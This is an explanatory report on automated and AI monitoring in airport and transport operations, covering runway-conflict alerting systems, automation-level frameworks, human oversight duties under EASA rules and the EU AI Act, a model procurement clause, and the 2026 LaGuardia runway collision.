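# AI monitoring in airports and other transport infrastructure: specification, human oversight and assurance

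## Monitoring systems in airports and the people who use them

An operational monitoring system is software that takes in live data on an operation and shows, warns of or predicts events for the staff who run it. Airports have used such systems for decades, mostly to keep aircraft and vehicles from colliding on runways. Railways, road authorities, ports and power grids also have their own. Some newer systems use machine learning, where developers fit a model to example data instead of writing out its rules. With nearly all monitoring systems, a person remains responsible for the live operation. This person, called the operator, may be a tower controller, a traffic manager or a train dispatcher, for example.

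Whoever orders or approves a monitoring system has to specify both the software and how people will work with it. A detection is useful only if someone with the authority to act learns of it in time, and a dependable warning may change how carefully that person watches. Air traffic control has the longest record on both points. Its standard hazard is the runway incursion, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, counts about five a day, according to the business-aviation trade association NBAA (2025), though most are not close calls.

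### Who watches a landing aircraft

Job titles and the division of duties differ between countries, and somewhat between airports. When an airliner is bound for a large US airport, the traffic flow manager deals with the flight first, often before it has taken off. This person compares the arrivals expected in each hour with the number the runways can accept, and can hold flights at their departure airports, reroute them or spread them out. If a runway closes, the flow manager cuts the arrival rate, but this does little for an aircraft already on its descent.

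An approach controller takes over some tens of miles from the airport, usually working in a radar room with no view of the runway. The controller assigns headings, heights and speeds until the aircraft is in line with its runway and properly spaced behind the one ahead. If the gap gets too small, the controller can slow the aircraft, turn it, or take it off the approach and bring it round again.

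A few miles from touchdown, the crew switches to the frequency of the tower controller, who controls the runway and clears aircraft to land. If something is in the way, the tower controller can tell the crew to go around (abandon the landing and climb), stop a departure, or order a vehicle off the runway. The crew can also go around without being told to. At Chicago Midway on 25 February 2025, a business jet crossed a runway in front of a Boeing 737 on approach. According to NBAA, the 737's crew noticed the jet seconds before touching down and broke off the landing.

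Once the aircraft has left the runway, a ground controller in the same tower directs it along the taxiways, as well as the tugs, fire engines and maintenance trucks that share them. The ground controller can stop any of this traffic, but needs the tower controller's agreement before sending it across an active runway. Responsibility commonly passes to the airport or an airline at the edge of the apron, the area where aircraft park. Apron staff guide the aircraft onto its stand and can signal the pilot to stop. They then run the unloading, fuelling and boarding, and can halt any of it. The airport operations centre allocates stands, arranges runway inspections and calls out emergency services. Its staff can take a stand out of use or have a runway closed, but do not normally instruct moving aircraft.

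These people work on timescales ranging from hours for the flow manager to seconds for the tower controller. A wrong-runway warning would be nearly worthless in the operations centre, because nobody there talks to the crew, and a forecast of tomorrow morning's congestion would be just as little use to the tower controller.

### The main kinds of system

**Surface surveillance.** Tower controllers mostly look out of the window, which fails them in fog, at night and behind buildings. Radar aimed at the airfield helps, but the patent *Airport surface safety logic* points out that such radar on its own does not identify conflicts for the controller. The system that US hub airports use adds that step. FAA's *Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X)* lists five sources of data:

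- radar that scans the runways and taxiways
- multilateration, which works out the position of a transponder from the slightly different times at which its signal reaches several receivers
- the airport's ordinary surveillance radar
- ADS-B, by which aircraft and vehicles broadcast their own satellite-derived positions
- flight plans, from which the system takes identities

ASDE-X merges all this into one moving map, which can include vehicles without transponders because radar is among the inputs. A reference article also titled *Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X)* explains that an added component, the safety logic, checks whether the current or projected movements of any two objects could lead to a collision and, if so, sounds an alarm that identifies the objects and their locations. The safety logic is rule-based software, and engineers set the distances, speeds and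 runway states that trigger an alarm.

A related system does the same job at nine more sites, including San Francisco and Anchorage. FAA's *ADS-B Airport Surface Surveillance Capability (ASSC)* also describes the system sending data to runway status lights, red lights in the pavement that warn pilots and drivers directly when a runway is unsafe to enter.

Most US towers had no such system, and in late 2023 the FAA began the Surface Awareness Initiative (SAI) to give them a cheaper display. It relies on ADS-B and has no surface radar. In June 2025 it also had no conflict alerts at Nashville, Austin, Burbank, San Antonio and other airports, a director at Saab, one of the three suppliers, told NBAA. He said the FAA had left out features that might slow the rollout, and could add alerts later. His account is easier to believe because it concerns the limits of a product his own company supplies.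 A truck without a transmitter does not appear on an ADS-B-only map, so the FAA is fitting transmitters to its own vehicles and offering airports grants for theirs, as AVweb's *FAA Adds 55 Towers to uAvionix SAI Program* reports. Where the map has no alerts, controllers have to spot conflicts themselves.

**Wrong-runway warnings.** Approach Runway Verification (ARV) gives the controller a visual and audible alert when a pilot cleared to land on one runway lines up with a neighbouring runway or a taxiway by mistake (FAA, 2024). It also covers aircraft lined up with the wrong airport. ARV compares the aircraft's path with the surface it should be heading for, and fixed rules are enough for this task.

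**Runway-occupancy displays.** The Runway Incursion Device (RID), which the FAA calls a memory aid, shows which of up to eight runways are occupied or closed. It needs no learned model and makes no predictions. It is meant to remind controllers who have forgotten that a runway is occupied, for example by a mowing crew. It replaces various older devices that towers used for the same purpose.

The newest official counts for these three tools come from FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026).

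| Tool | In operation on 2 September 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Surface Awareness Initiative | 100 towers | 220 in all, 44 of them between September and the end of 2026 |
| Approach Runway Verification | more than 260 facilities | no total given |
| Runway Incursion Device | more than 56 towers | 74 by the end of 2026 |

The RID target is older than the count and dates from the device's launch, when it was working at four airports (Walsh, *FAA Introduces New Runway Incursion Device*). ARV has grown fastest, from 13 towers in March 2024. The hubs are also due for new equipment. In its *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet*, the FAA promises replacement surface radars at 44 airports, the same number that ASDE-X and its sister system cover together. These figures count equipment and do not show how many incursions it has prevented or how often it has given a false alarm.

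**Camera-based towers.** In a remote or digital tower, controllers watch screens instead of looking out of a window. Cameras on a mast supply a 360-degree picture, others pan and zoom, and the control room may be miles from the runway. Controllers provide the same services as in an ordinary tower, and it makes no difference to the pilot, according to an FAA (2023) briefing. *Digital Towers Operational at Two Airports* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 6 November 2026 that the first two in the United States, at Bartow in Florida and Kenai in Alaska, were operational. Europe is well ahead. London City has worked entirely from a remote tower since 2021 (The Washington Times, 2025), and a single centre in Norway handles more than a dozen airfields, according to *First Digital Towers in U.S. Now Online, More Approved* (AIN, 2026). The FAA plans five more digital towers in the United States, all at airports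 that now have no tower.

A plain video wall makes no predictions and raises no alerts, but suppliers add features to it. At Bartow, the video can show boxes around aircraft, lines marking the approach slope, and thermal images for darkness and fog (Airport Improvement, 2025). A box around an aircraft may come from an image detector trained on thousands of pictures, or from a transponder position laid over the video. The two can look the same on screen but fail differently, so a buyer has to ask which one is on offer. A trained detector may miss an aircraft if its type or the lighting conditions were rare in the training pictures, while an overlay leaves out anything that does not transmit.

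**Turnaround monitoring.** Machine learning is the normal method on the apron. Cameras film a parked aircraft, and an image-recognition model logs events such as the arrival of the fuel truck or the opening of a hold door, so that staff can see early that a departure will be late. *A Practitioner's Guide to Safe & Compliant AI Solutions in Airport Operations* (Airport Intelligence and Jetpack.AI, 2026) uses turnaround analysis as its first worked example. Airports Council International Europe, the airports' trade body, commissioned the guide. It is good evidence of what suppliers offer and what airports hope to gain, such as higher throughput and lower maintenance costs, but much weaker evidence that the products deliver those gains. An error here usually causes a delay of minutes, so the apron is a sensible place to learn how such models behave.

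**Flow prediction.** Tools for flow managers forecast demand, congestion and the complexity of the traffic in each block of airspace. Some use conventional statistics and simulation, and others use learned models. A few also recommend action, including the FAA's new SMART platform, which draws on 200 data streams according to the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink, who leads human performance management at the Austrian air traffic service Austro Control, discusses the maturity of such tools in *Automate to illuminate*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade association for air navigation services. She describes rule-based alarms, known as deterministic safety nets, as established technology. Complexity forecasting and decision support, she says, are in early use at a few providers or in shadow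 trials, where the software runs on live data without affecting traffic. Austro Control also computes fatigue-risk indices for its staff from live data to help plan shifts and sectors.

The label "AI" is a poor guide to how a monitoring system works. Airport Intelligence and Jetpack.AI reproduce the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classification, which covers machine learning, expert systems built from hand-written logic, and statistical methods such as Bayesian estimation. Under that definition, a supplier can honestly sell a set of fixed alarm rules as AI. The difference matters to whoever approves the system, because rules and trained models need different evidence. An engineer can read a rule, find its threshold and test values on either side. A trained model has no such rule to inspect, so confidence in it has to come largely from the data used to develop it and its measured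 performance. Many products combine a learned detector with hand-written alarm rules, and each part needs its own kind of evidence.

### From sensor to action

All warning systems pass information along the same chain, whatever method they use. Suppose a maintenance truck drives onto a runway while an airliner is on final approach.

1. *Sensor.* Radar picks up an echo from the truck, or a receiver picks up its broadcast position.
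2. *Track.* Software links successive measurements to one object and estimates where it is, how fast it is moving and in which direction. It attaches an identity if it can.
3. *Prediction.* The software projects both tracks forward and finds that truck and airliner will be on the runway together.
4. *Alert.* The predicted conflict meets the alarm criteria, and the tower display flashes and sounds.
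5. *Human action.* The controller takes in the alarm, looks, decides and speaks on the radio. The crew hears the instruction and begins to climb.

A fault early in the chain affects every later stage. If the tracking software splits the truck into two objects, or loses it behind a hangar, even sound alarm rules will give wrong results. Gertz (2007), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, worked on this problem with the runway status lights at Dallas/Fort Worth, where known anomalies in the merged surveillance data affected the safety logic that operated the lights. A package of algorithms that cleaned up the data first substantially reduced the effect.

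Each link in the chain also takes time. An airliner on approach at 140 knots covers about 72 metres a second, so from one nautical mile out it reaches the runway in roughly 26 seconds. The SAI contracts require the tower display to update within one second of a change. The time that people need at the end of the chain is much less predictable, and some designs shorten it by sending the warning straight to the cockpit. Runway status lights and Honeywell's SURF-A both do this. SURF-A gives pilots spoken and visual alerts when they are on a collision course, and three Phoenix airports are to test it, according to *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* (Daleo, 2026). With these designs, however, the controller may learn of the danger only when an aircraft unexpectedly climbs away.

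The chain can fail through a miss, when a real danger triggers no warning, or a false alert, when there is a warning but no real danger. In a miss at LaGuardia in March 2026, an Air Canada regional jet and a fire truck collided, and NTD's *New Air Traffic Control Facilities to Launch in 8 US Airports* reports that the runway warning system had given no alarm. Designers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, since an alarm that goes off sooner and on weaker evidence catches more real conflicts but also responds to more harmless coincidences.

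Two further terms describe the operator's role. An operator in the loop takes part in each decision, with enough understanding and time to change it, as a tower controller does when checking the runway before clearing each aircraft to land. An operator on the loop supervises a process that runs without them and can step in. Aviation professionals tend to insist that software should only support decisions. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports that participants at a forum of about 240 professionals in Brussels rejected the idea of AI as a decision-maker in safety management. That principle settles who is formally responsible, but the operator's role can still change in practice without any change in procedure. For example, a controller who used to scan the runway and now waits for the alarm has moved from in the loop towards on the loop.

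Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than the situation requires, so that the operator notices its failures late or misses them. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave none, without using other available evidence. Suppose a tower has had wrong-runway warnings for two years and they have always been right. A controller who gradually stops looking at where arrivals are pointing has become complacent. It would be automation bias if an aircraft lined up with a taxiway, no alert sounded, and the controller took the silence as proof that all was well, although the aircraft was in plain view.

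## Deciding what the system may do and what the operator keeps

A specification must first settle what the system does and what the operator does, because most other requirements depend on this division. If a tool only marks a truck on a map, the buyer mainly needs an accurate picture. If it can order an airliner to go around, the buyer also needs a way to cancel the order, a rule for disagreements between controller and machine, and much stronger evidence that the machine is right. When the division isn't written down, people settle it by habit. For example, a controller may stop scanning the runway and wait for the alarm.

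### Stages and levels

Engineers long described automation on a single scale. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives a version with ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the human. It always tells the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

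This ladder covers decisions but not the work that comes before them. A surveillance system that merges five sources of data into one reliable map still sits at step 1 because it proposes nothing. The National Research Council therefore gave information gathering its own scale. A system ranks higher on that scale if it filters out irrelevant traffic, sends information to the people who need it, and converts raw positions into usable measures such as time to contact. It also ranks higher if it reports a confidence level, cross-checks its sensors, and can process requests in ordinary language. A third scale, with only two values, records whether a person or the machine carries out the action.

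Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, extended this into the version that most designers now use. It divides a task into four stages:

- acquiring information, which means sensing and registering what is there
- analysing it, which includes predicting what will happen next
- deciding what to do
- carrying out the decision

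A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. The overall degree of automation rises when the machine takes on later stages of the task or has more authority at any stage.

Designers can also use the model as a procedure. They propose a level of automation for each stage, then ask how it would affect the operator's workload, situational awareness, vigilance and skill. If the answers are acceptable, they consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and revise the levels where necessary. The procedure starts with the operator because automation, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

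Three versions of a tool could help a tower controller when a truck drives onto a runway while an airliner is on final approach.

| Stage | Version that shows | Version that advises | Version that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Merges radar and transponder data into one map | Same | Same |
| Analysing it | Projects both tracks, highlights the conflict and sounds an alarm | Same | Same |
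| Deciding | Controller works out what to do | Tool proposes sending the airliner around | Tool selects the go-around |
| Carrying it out | Controller speaks on the radio | Controller speaks on the radio | Tool transmits the instruction unless the controller cancels it within a few seconds |

The three versions are at steps 1, 4 and 6 of the ten-step ladder. A variant of the advising tool that transmits its proposal when the controller presses a key would be at step 5. All of them are equally automated in the first two stages, so they need equally good tracking and prediction, and all will miss the truck if the sensors miss it.

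The controller's job differs between the two versions more than the table shows. In the showing version the controller has to find an answer, while in the advising version the controller has to judge one already on the screen. Judging it properly still requires looking at the traffic and thinking the problem through, which takes far longer than accepting the proposal.

For the decision stage, the National Research Council recommended lower levels of automation where the consequences are uncertain and risky. Its example of a task that can safely be automated further is handing an aircraft over to the next controller, because the outcome is easy to predict. Sending an instruction to an aircraft is less suitable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. A go-around is clearly also less suitable, because the climbing airliner may meet a departure ahead of it or traffic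 from a crossing runway.

Time pressure, however, is a reason to let the system act without waiting for a person. With the airliner 26 seconds from the runway, a slow human decision may be no better than none. Runway status lights and cockpit alerts save time and still leave the decision to a person, but that person is a pilot or driver, who sees less of the surrounding traffic than the controller does.

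The stages model provides useful terms for writing specifications, but it is less dependable for predicting how people will behave. In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe operators in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. A buyer can use the model to state who does what, but should base any claim about controllers' performance on tests with controllers.

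### EASA's levels

EASA has its own classification, which applies only to AI. It sets this out in a series of concept papers, where it develops future requirements in public before making binding rules. EASA describes Issue 2 (March 2024) as "a first set of usable objectives" for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. The worked or planned examples in that issue include software that spots debris on a runway. EASA published the proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says it covers further techniques, including symbolic AI, and Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. The sub-levels in the table follow a blog post on the proposed text, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), and the last column applies them to the runway tool.

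| Level | What the system does | What the person keeps | Runway example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses data in the background, with no link to a decision | Everything, with no direct contact with the system | None of the three versions |
| 1A | Sharpens what the user perceives | Every decision | Shows the conflict |
| 1B | Helps the user choose a decision or action | Every decision | Advises a go-around |
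| 2A (cooperation) | Selects and carries out actions to help the user reach a goal | Full control, including override at any moment | Transmits the go-around unless cancelled |
| 2B (collaboration) | Pursues a shared goal with the user and exchanges information about the situation | Override, and most of the responsibility | Works out with the controller which arrival to send around |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | A remote safeguard, able to step in when alerted | Runs the runway and calls a distant controller when in difficulty |
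| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | No part in the operation | Runs the runway alone |

A system leaves Level 0 on this scale once a user deals with it directly. It reaches Level 2 when it can decide or act automatically, even if a person oversees it, and Level 3 when it has full authority and the person is either on call or absent. Responsibility changes most between Levels 2 and 3, because the human still carries most of it up to Level 2B. The approval-key variant is close to the border between Levels 1 and 2, because the controller decides but the tool carries out the action.

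The proposed text also narrows what counts as AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it distinguishes traditional programs, whose rules engineers wrote by hand and can trace, from systems that draw their own inferences from a base of knowledge. On that reading, a fixed alarm rule has no EASA level, even if the supplier sells it as AI. It can still create complacency, so a buyer should divide the work between the rule and the operator as it would for AI. The stages model helps because it applies to any automation.

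The buyer also learns little from a level about whether the person can do the job that remains. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) stated that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It asks for a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, a means of override, a way to recover, and clearly assigned responsibility. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, which decisions the system may influence, and what nobody should use it for.

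This test matters commercially because of a principle in the same paper. Some AI tools that aviation organisations use may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on the output without such a check, EASA wants qualification in proportion to the risk. A supplier can therefore avoid a good deal of work by writing that the controller verifies every alert. That may be true when there is plenty of time, but with 26 seconds left a controller can only glance at the runway and the display. This falls short of independent verification, and in fog the controller may see nothing when looking at the runway.

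### How far to go

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that coordinates research on modernising air traffic management, wants to go a long way. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* gives the human one of four roles as automation increases:

- At level 1, the *enhanced decision-maker* makes all decisions with the help of an overview of the feasible options.
- At level 2, the *director* evaluates the solution that the automation considers best, improves it if necessary and has the final say.
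- At level 3, the *supervisor* chooses which tasks or aircraft to give to the automation, and can override it.
- At level 4, the *safeguarder* supervises a system that runs by itself until it nears the limits of its design and suggests a return to a lower level.

SESAR's levels do not match EASA's. A SESAR level 2 system proposes actions and the human has the final say, while an EASA Level 2 system can act automatically. A contract that specifies only "Level 2" could therefore lead to a dispute.

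In the roadmap, SESAR Joint Undertaking expects European air traffic management to be at level 0 in 2030, with machine learning gradually entering flow management, control and airport work. The target is level 2 for 2035 and level 4, in certain phases of flight, for 2045. By then, machines would exchange most routine messages and voice would no longer be the main means of communication. One reason for these targets is that traffic is becoming more complex. Another is flexibility, because controllers could serve a wider area if their competence depended more on operating the system and less on knowing a particular sector. On safety, SESAR Joint Undertaking wants automation to handle situations, including the decision and the action, at least as well as when a human is involved.

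The *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, criticises "left over" design, in which automation handles routine work and hands rare, complex situations back to people. The SESAR roadmap divides work in a very similar way, with humans concentrating on whatever is too complex for the automation. IFATCA expects controllers in that position to lose the skills they need to handle surprises, because they no longer build a mental picture of the traffic, plan a strategy and monitor the result. It wants them to stay active in the core work of control, with software that recommends and explains.

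New tools often add to workload by bringing more information and coordination, and IFATCA accepts the extra work only if safety and resilience improve. It would measure the improvement by how well staff predict, monitor and respond to disturbances, and give less weight to throughput and delay. It also argues that controllers cannot fairly be held fully responsible for the errors of opaque automation when they had no influence over its design or validation. In its view, responsibility should follow actual control and knowledge, so designers, manufacturers, regulators and service providers should share it.

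The roadmap addresses several of these worries, though it does not mention IFATCA by name. The SESAR Joint Undertaking promises to involve the workforce from the early stages of design, test systems with their end users, make AI interpretable, and change training so that controllers keep the right skills. It also plans to watch for early signs that performance is getting worse. The system should detect when it is nearing its limits and suggest stepping down, so that the human is not simply handed an emergency.

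In reply to the case for capacity, IFATCA argues that AI can help without taking over separation, the task of keeping aircraft apart. It sees promise in better prediction from large amounts of weather and flow data, and in processing speech and images. For the core tasks, it suspects that research expectations may be too ambitious. It also asks for procedures, displays and training for times when automation is "unavailable or misleading". Misleading automation exposes a weakness in the safeguarder role, which depends on the system detecting every kind of trouble it cannot handle, because a system that is confidently wrong will not request help.

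Both organisations have an interest in the outcome, because SESAR exists to modernise the system and IFATCA represents the people whose work would change. Neither document reports an experiment that would settle the matter. The National Research Council listed the points at which controllers are vulnerable, beginning with detecting unexpected, infrequent events, then projecting complicated flight paths and holding information in memory. These weaknesses support automating the detection of runway conflicts, and count against a job that consists mainly of waiting for rare failures. The Council's praise for human problem-solving carries less weight today because it compared people with the computers of 1998, but human vigilance has not improved as computers have.

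For the runway tool, the two positions are closer than the general argument suggests. IFATCA does not object to software that finds the truck and raises an alarm, and under SESAR's 2035 target the controller still makes the final decision. They disagree about a version that acts as well as warns. The case for that version is strongest if controllers often cannot respond in time and weakest if it makes them worse at responding when it fails, and a buyer can measure both.

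### Which law applies

The EU's AI Act places most of its demands on high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but does not list airports, railways or ports. Aviation, rail and marine equipment are covered through Annex I, which lists existing EU product laws. Under this route, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product must need a third-party conformity assessment.

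A safety component is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or is one whose failure would endanger them. The draft guidelines count detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as a safety function, so a runway-conflict alert clearly meets the definition. A camera system that only predicts late departures normally does not, unless its failure could hurt someone.

The boundary is less clear for warnings to a human operator. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, treats AI that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but leaves out analysis software that does not directly change anything on the road. It also leaves out a tool that warns a power-grid control centre of coming outages. One reason it gives is that the tool merely adds to the operator's options, and a mistaken warning creates no outage. That reasoning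 covers false alerts, but not an outage that the tool misses and operators fail to catch because they have come to expect a warning, even though the Commission's own guidelines list false negatives among the failures that can make something a safety component. Buyers would do well to check how their staff will use a warning tool before accepting that it is not high-risk.

Even aviation systems that qualify as high-risk do not come under the full Act. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, confirms that only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly for the group of sector laws that includes civil aviation. One of these, Article 108, changes the EU's aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes detailed aviation rules about AI safety components.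 The Omnibus adds the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Aviation authorities keep their own approval procedures. EASA has already proposed detailed specifications in response, in a notice of 10 November 2025.

Article 14 contains the requirements on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the amended Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

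- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state

The AI Act's requirement on automation bias has limited reach. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias itself appears in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign competent people to oversight, but the awareness duty does not apply to it. Staffing, workload and habit may matter as much as anything on the screen, and the provider controls none of them. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect enforcement to be difficult, since it is often impossible to say what the unbiased decision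 would have been. This is less of a problem on a runway, where recordings usually show afterwards whether there was a conflict, though it is still hard to prove why a controller failed to see it.

Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both suppliers and operators to account. An operator can do much the same in a contract now, for example by requiring the supplier to show in trials that controllers catch a stated share of the system's misses. A training slide warning against over-reliance would give poor protection, though it might satisfy a narrow reading of Article 14.

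The stop requirement also needs care in a live operation. Switching off an advisory tool is simple because the controllers can carry on without it. But if a system is issuing instructions to aircraft, an abrupt halt could leave several without guidance, so a safe state has to include somebody ready to take over. Proposed Issue 3 is meant to adapt oversight to Level 3 systems. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it allows remote oversight, where a person steps in after an alert, and delegated oversight, where an independent system imitates a watchful human. Delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with an article that calls for oversight by "natural persons".

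The high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready, so the Omnibus changed the dates. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

| System | When the obligations apply |
|---|---|
| AI in road traffic and the other uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
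| AI in products under the sector laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Civil aviation AI | Through new aviation rules; the duty to take the AI Act into account has applied since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk systems already in service before the relevant date | Generally only after a significant change of design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in service |

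A road authority buying a traffic system today will probably still be using it when Article 14 starts to apply, and specifying the oversight functions now is cheaper than adding them later. For a control tower, the relevant date is when the aviation rules that incorporate these requirements start to apply.

In the United States, the main federal rules on this point govern agencies' own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for the executive branch, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for such systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, staff training, and human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable. An agency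 must stop using a system that does not comply unless it obtains a waiver.

The FAA runs air traffic control, so the memorandum can apply to a machine-learning alert in an FAA tower, but it does not directly bind a private company that films aircraft on the apron. An agency could argue that an alert is not a "principal basis" because it is one aid among several. That argument is hard to defend if controllers in practice act when the alert sounds and relax when it is silent.

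### A model clause

The clause below is for the advising version of the runway tool, at EASA Level 1B. Its times are illustrative, and a buyer should replace them with values from simulator trials with its own controllers. They assume that an aircraft is arriving at 140 knots and that the system alerts the tower controller 40 seconds before it reaches the runway threshold, when it is about 2,900 metres away. If the controller does not respond within 8 seconds, the system alerts colleagues. If they take another 7 seconds to respond, the aircraft is 1,800 metres away and the crew has 25 seconds to hear the instruction and climb.

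The system warns the tower controller of predicted runway conflicts and proposes one action, but does not transmit to aircraft or vehicles. Staff shall not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a runway is clear. The tower controller on duty decides whether to follow the proposal and can reject it with a single action, without giving a reason at the time. Only the tower supervisor can switch the system off, and shall tell all affected positions first. For an arriving aircraft, the system shall give the alert at least 40 seconds before the aircraft reaches the runway threshold, and the tower controller shall issue an instruction or reject the proposal within 8 seconds. If the controller does neither, the system shall also sound the alert at the ground controller's and supervisor's positions. Either may order a go-around on the tower frequency, and one of them shall respond within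 a further 7 seconds. If neither does, the alert shall continue at all three positions until the conflict ends. The crew may go around on its own authority at any time. If the system loses the data it needs, it shall announce this at all three positions within 2 seconds, and the supervisor shall then apply the agreed procedure for working without it, including wider spacing between arrivals where necessary. The supplier is responsible for misses within the stated operational domain, the air traffic service for staffing, training and procedures, and the controller for decisions made with the information and time actually available.

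Under item 5, nobody warns the crew if all three people are silent. The buyer could close this gap by having the system broadcast the go-around after 15 seconds. That would turn an advisory tool into one that acts unless a person stops it, which puts it at step 6 on the ten-step ladder and at EASA Level 2, with a heavier burden of proof. A false alert during a busy minute could then send an airliner around without any controller having decided to do so.

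## Specifying what the system must detect and when it must warn

The model clause for the runway tool requires an alert 40 seconds before an arriving aircraft reaches the runway, and an announcement if the system loses the data it needs. Neither requirement would have helped at LaGuardia Airport in New York on 22 March 2026, when a landing regional jet hit a fire engine. Forty seconds before the jet reached the runway, the fire engine was standing still and had no permission to cross. The surveillance system was running, but its display showed two vehicles when there were seven.

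### The LaGuardia collision

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its first findings a month later. The times, speeds and distances here come from NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), with most units converted.

Six fire and rescue vehicles and a police vehicle had to cross runway 4 to reach an aircraft that had declared an emergency near Terminal B. Jazz Aviation flight 646, operating for Air Canada from Montreal, was approaching the same runway with 76 people on board. Two controllers were on duty, each with at least 18 years' experience. The ground controller, who was also in charge of the tower, was coordinating the emergency, so the tower controller was handling both the tower and ground radio frequencies. Newsday (2026) reported that traffic after 10 p.m. was more than double the schedule.

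| Time | Flight 646 | Convoy and tower |
|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | Five miles out; receives clearance to land | Vehicles still at the fire station |
| 23:35:47 | 3.7 nautical miles from the crossing point | Another transmission drowns the convoy's first call to the tower |
| 23:36:51 | 1.2 nautical miles away | Red lights at the crossing come on; the leading fire engine, Truck 1, stands 140 m from the runway |
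| 23:37:04 | 1,340 m away, 40 m above the ground | Controller clears "Truck 1 and company" to cross |
| 23:37:07 | 1,130 m away | Truck 1 reads back the clearance and moves off |
| 23:37:12 | 780 m away, 9 m up | Controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then tells Truck 1 to stop |
| 23:37:17 | Main wheels touch down 440 m away | Truck 1 is past the hold line, where vehicles must wait, at 39 km/h |
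| 23:37:20 | Brakes and reverse thrust | Controller repeats the order; Truck 1 is just over 30 m from the runway at 47 km/h |
| 23:37:21 | Still slowing | Red lights go out |
| about 23:37:24 | Hits Truck 1 at about 90 knots | Truck 1 has begun to turn left |

Both pilots died. Thirty-nine people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries.

ASDE-X, the surveillance system in the tower, gave no alert. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so the system depended on radar to find them. While they waited close together, their radar echoes merged and separated, and the software could not form what NTSB calls high-confidence tracks. Without a reliable track for Truck 1 to compare with the jet's, it predicted no conflict. Technicians had done the system's weekly maintenance the day before.

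The red runway entrance lights did work. ASDE-X switches them on when an aircraft approaches to land, whether or not anything is waiting to cross, so they needed only the jet's track, which was good. Truck 1 drove past them. Under FAA guidance, these lights "take priority over any ATC instructions", according to FOD News' *FAA Report* (2026). They are designed to go out two or three seconds before the aircraft reaches each crossing, and they did so as the truck arrived at the runway's edge. The truck also carried a tablet that showed nearby traffic and could alert the crew when they approached a runway, but could not warn of a collision.

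The orders to stop had little effect. The truck's turret operator remembered hearing "stop stop stop" on the tower frequency but not knowing who it was for. He realized it was for his truck only when he heard the call sign, and then noticed that the truck was already on the runway.

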